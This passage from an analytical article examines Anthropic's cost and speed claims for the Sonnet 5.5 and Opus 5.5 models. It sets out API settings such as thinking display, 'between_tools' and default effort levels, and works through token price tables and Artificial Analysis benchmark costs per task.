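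Time per task can therefore improve by much more or much less than 30%. In Claude Code, suwa_nobu found that Sonnet 5.5's median time was 38% shorter than Sonnet 5's on the orders but 26% longer on the log.

### API changes that affect how fast it feels

Sonnet 5.5 may seem slower to some users even when it finishes sooner, because their applications can show them less while they wait. An agent often writes notes between tool calls, for example to say that it has found a bug and will now run the tests. Sonnet 5.5 puts these notes in thinking blocks, which hold the model's reasoning and which Anthropic returns empty by default.

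An application that used to show the notes as they arrived now shows nothing between tool calls. Suppose an agent took 60 seconds on Sonnet 5 and showed a note every ten seconds. On Sonnet 5.5 it might finish in 45 seconds but show nothing until the end, and some users would probably think it had crashed. The change doesn't cause an error, so a developer could easily miss it until someone complains.

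She can bring the text back by changing the `display` setting. Anthropic is also testing an `updates` option for this setting on its larger Fable and Mythos models. This option returns short progress notes but leaves out the rest of the reasoning.

The other solution is the `between_tools` setting, which turns off up-front thinking, the reasoning the model does before it starts to answer. The model still writes short notes between tool calls, which the application can display. The setting works at high effort or below, and Anthropic rejects requests that combine it with xhigh or max. High is the API default, so developers can use the setting without lowering the effort from the default.

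According to Anthropic, developers could turn off reasoning on Sonnet 5 by setting thinking to `disabled`, but Sonnet 5.5 doesn't accept that value. If developers fix the resulting error when they upgrade by simply deleting the setting, the model uses its default and may reason before it answers.

The table below shows how that could affect a 200-token reply. It assumes a one-second wait, 500 tokens of reasoning when the model reasons, and output speeds of 100 tokens per second for Sonnet 5 and 130 for Sonnet 5.5.

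| | Tokens before the answer | Answer starts after | Reply finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, `disabled` | 0 | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Sonnet 5.5, default | 500 | 4.8 s | 6.4 s |
| Sonnet 5.5, `between_tools` | 0 | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |

With the default setting, the reply takes more than twice as long as on Sonnet 5, even though the new model writes 30% faster. With `between_tools`, it takes 15% less time than on Sonnet 5. Skipping the reasoning could make answers to harder questions worse, so `between_tools` suits a chatbot that looks up opening hours better than an agent planning a change to a large program.

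## The similar claim made for Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September 2026, six days before Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and said it cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. Much of that saving comes from lower token prices, which Sonnet 5.5 did not get at launch. But at max effort on a set of coding tests, Opus 5.5 cost 21% more per task than Opus 5.

### The claim and the new prices

Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5* that the 40% refers to the total cost of a task, for typical workloads at default settings. Anthropic, on its product page also titled *Claude Opus 5.5*, calls the figure an estimate for typical workloads "billed by token" and doesn't mention settings.

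These are the prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Kind of token | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, not cached | 5.00 | 4.00 | −20% |
| Cache write, five minutes | 6.25 | 5.00 | −20% |
| Cache write, one hour | 10.00 | 8.00 | −20% |
| Cache read | 0.50 | 0.20 | −60% |
| Output | 25.00 | 20.00 | −20% |

Every Opus 5.5 price fell by at least 20%, so a customer whose token use stays the same saves at least that much. Sonnet 5.5's price did not change, so a customer saves only by using fewer tokens.

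Cache reads on Opus 5.5 cost a twentieth of the input price instead of the usual tenth. Vonk notes that Anthropic had already made cache reads four times cheaper on Fable 5.1 a few weeks earlier.

### Where the 40% comes from

A 20% price cut leaves 80% of the bill. Getting down to 60% requires cutting the rest by a quarter (0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75), which can come from using fewer tokens or from the larger cut in the price of cache reads.

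If cache reads made up a share s of the bill on Opus 5, the same tokens on Opus 5.5 cost this fraction of the old bill:

0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s = 0.8 − 0.4s

The last column of the table shows how much token use would have to grow, equally across all token types, to cancel the saving.

| Cache reads as a share of the Opus 5 bill | Saving from prices alone | Further cut needed for 40% | Growth in tokens that cancels the saving |
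|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% (the ten-turn example) | 30% | 14% | 43% |
| 40% | 36% | 6% | 56% |
| 50% | 40% | none | 67% |

The ten-turn task used earlier would cost 56.3 cents on Opus 5 and 39.3 cents on Opus 5.5 with the same tokens. If Opus 5.5 finished in eight turns, the task would cost 32.6 cents, a saving of 42%. On a task of about 36 turns, the new prices alone would save 40%.

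Vonk reports that Anthropic says cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. If that is true of typical workloads on Opus 5, the price changes alone would save more than 40%. But Anthropic also attributes the saving to fewer tokens per task. The two statements are consistent if "typical workloads" include many chats and short jobs, where the model rereads little.

If cache reads made up about 40% of the bill, as Anthropic's October price cut for Sonnet 5.5 suggested for agentic work, Opus 5.5 would need to use only 6% fewer tokens to reach the advertised 40% saving. The claimed saving is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5.5 works much more efficiently. Sonnet 5.5's saving, by contrast, had to come entirely from using fewer tokens.

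### Two examples from Anthropic

Vonk also describes Anthropic's examples of individual jobs. In one, Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a 200,000-line codebase for an early tester in under three hours. Opus 5 had taken over 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. With a similar mix of tokens, the job would cost at least 68% less on Opus 5.5, which used 40% as many tokens at no more than 80% of the old prices. That is a real gain in efficiency, but it comes from one job that Anthropic chose to publicise.

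The other example provides less evidence about token use. In an internal test, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each translated HAProxy, a program that spreads network traffic across servers, from the programming language C to Rust. Opus 5.5 took 9.5 hours, compared with 12 for Fable 5.1, and cost 51% less. Its cache reads cost 20% less than Fable 5.1's and its other tokens cost 60% less, so with identical token use it would have cost between 20% and 60% less. The price difference alone could therefore account for the 51% saving.

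### The change in default effort

Opus 5 ran at high effort by default, while Opus 5.5 runs at medium. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) argues that this change explains most of the saving beyond the 20% price cut. A comparison at default settings includes the change, and lower effort usually uses fewer tokens. But the argument understates the possible effect of cheaper cache reads, which could account for 16 of the remaining 20 percentage points if they made up 40% of the bill.

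The change matters most to developers who set the effort level themselves. A developer who used high effort on Opus 5 and keeps it on Opus 5.5 gets the lower prices, but not any token saving from the new default. On the ten-turn task, she would save 30% if her token use stayed the same.

Results on the Intelligence Index suggest that the lower default effort does not make the work worse. Digital Matters reports that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 5's score at max effort for a little over a fifth of the cost. A customer who had left Opus 5 at high effort would save less.

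The cost claim is for medium effort, but Anthropic says nearly all of its published benchmark scores are at max effort, with Terminal-Bench 4.0 at xhigh. A customer who leaves the model at medium therefore shouldn't expect the scores in the launch table.

Some simple requests could become more expensive even at the default. Developers could turn off reasoning on Opus 5, but Opus 5.5 always has it on, so Vonk advises anyone who had disabled it to work out the saving for themselves. For example, sending 1,000 tokens of text and getting back a 20-token label costs 0.55 cents on Opus 5 without reasoning, and 0.44 cents on Opus 5.5 before any reasoning. Using 55 reasoning tokens would cancel that saving.

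### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis also tests models inside coding agents. According to its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, the current version of its Coding Agent Index is a simple average of three benchmarks, which cover changing code in software projects, completing tasks in a terminal and answering technical questions about codebases. The agent attempts each task three times. The cost per task is calculated from API prices, including those for cache writes and reads.

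On the version in use when Opus 5.5 came out, Artificial Analysis measured both models at max effort in Claude Code:

| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 | 66 | +6 points |
| Cost per task | $10.79 | $13.04 | +21% |
| All tokens per task | about 11.4 million | about 15.6 million | +37% |
| Output tokens per task | | | about 2.4 times as many |

Token use grew mostly in the expensive kinds of token, which explains an apparent discrepancy in the table. If cache reads were half of the old bill, token use could grow by 67% before the cost went up, but it grew by only 37%.

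Opus 5's tokens cost 95 cents per million on average. Cache reads cost 50 cents and every other kind costs at least $5, so at least 90% of the tokens must have been cache reads. Cache reads made up about half of the bill. The same reasoning gives an approximate split for Opus 5.5. Each figure below should be right to within about 30 cents.

| Cost per task | Opus 5 | Same tokens at Opus 5.5 prices | Opus 5.5 |
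|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $5.4 | $2.2 | $2.8 |
| Output and newly read text | $5.4 | $4.3 | $10.2 |
| Total | $10.8 | $6.5 | $13.0 |

If Opus 5.5 had used as many tokens as Opus 5, the new prices would have cut the bill by 40%, the same saving Anthropic advertised. Opus 5.5 cost twice that reduced amount because it wrote more and possibly read more new input. The additional 4.2 million tokens would have added only 84 cents if they had all been cache reads.

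The price cut offset part of this increase. At Opus 5's prices, the Opus 5.5 runs would have cost about $20 per task, more than 80% above Opus 5's cost.

The higher score makes up for some of the extra cost. If the scores are treated as success rates, Opus 5.5 costs $19.76 per solved task and Opus 5 costs $17.98, a difference of 10%. These figures are approximate, because one of the current benchmarks gives scores between 70% and 100% to work that passes its essential checks. For a team whose engineers have to repair failed attempts, Opus 5.5 could still easily be cheaper.

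Artificial Analysis notes that many people pay for coding agents through a subscription instead of by the token. Subscription prices stayed the same when Opus 5.5 came out, but Anthropic raised the five-hour usage limits, according to Vonk. Any saving therefore lets these customers do more work for the same price.

### Medium and max effort on the Intelligence Index

Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 per task at max effort on the Intelligence Index, which was also more than Opus 5 cost. Digital Matters reports that Opus 5.5 produced about 119,000 output tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5. At each model's price, that output cost $2.38 for Opus 5.5 and $1.83 for Opus 5, an increase of 30%.

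Opus 5.5 at medium effort cost a little over a fifth as much as Opus 5 at max, so raising its effort from medium to max multiplied its cost by more than four. For a developer who made that change to reproduce the launch scores, the extra cost on work like this would be many times the advertised saving.

### How the two releases compare

| | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving claimed by Anthropic | Up to 30% for most work | 40% on typical workloads |
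| Token prices at launch | Unchanged | 20% lower, cache reads 60% lower |
| Default effort on the API | High | Medium |
| Output tokens at max effort, Intelligence Index | +64% | +63% |
| Cost per task at max effort | +49% (Intelligence Index) | +21% (Coding Agent Index) |

For both models, Anthropic's claim is about ordinary use, while Artificial Analysis found the cost increases at max effort. The two percentages in the last row come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5.5 has the smaller problem.

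The output figures do come from the same index and are almost identical. Both models write over 60% more at max effort than the models they replaced. This was probably a deliberate change to the whole 5.5 family, since the output of two models is unlikely to grow by nearly the same proportion by chance. Anthropic may have let max effort run longer because customers who choose it care most about the result.

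The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices. Its new tokenizer raised the cost at every effort level, so customers could not avoid the increase by changing a setting. With the 5.5 models, users can avoid the cost of max effort by choosing a lower level.

The Opus claim is easier to rely on because Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.5 uses the default effort level. On Sonnet 5.5, a developer would have to lower the effort from the default to match Anthropic's strongest cost comparisons. The Opus price cut would also still save her money if her work needed as many tokens as before.

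Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Artificial Analysis' cost measurements for either model. It could defend the Opus claim without disputing them, because it limited that claim to default settings from the start.
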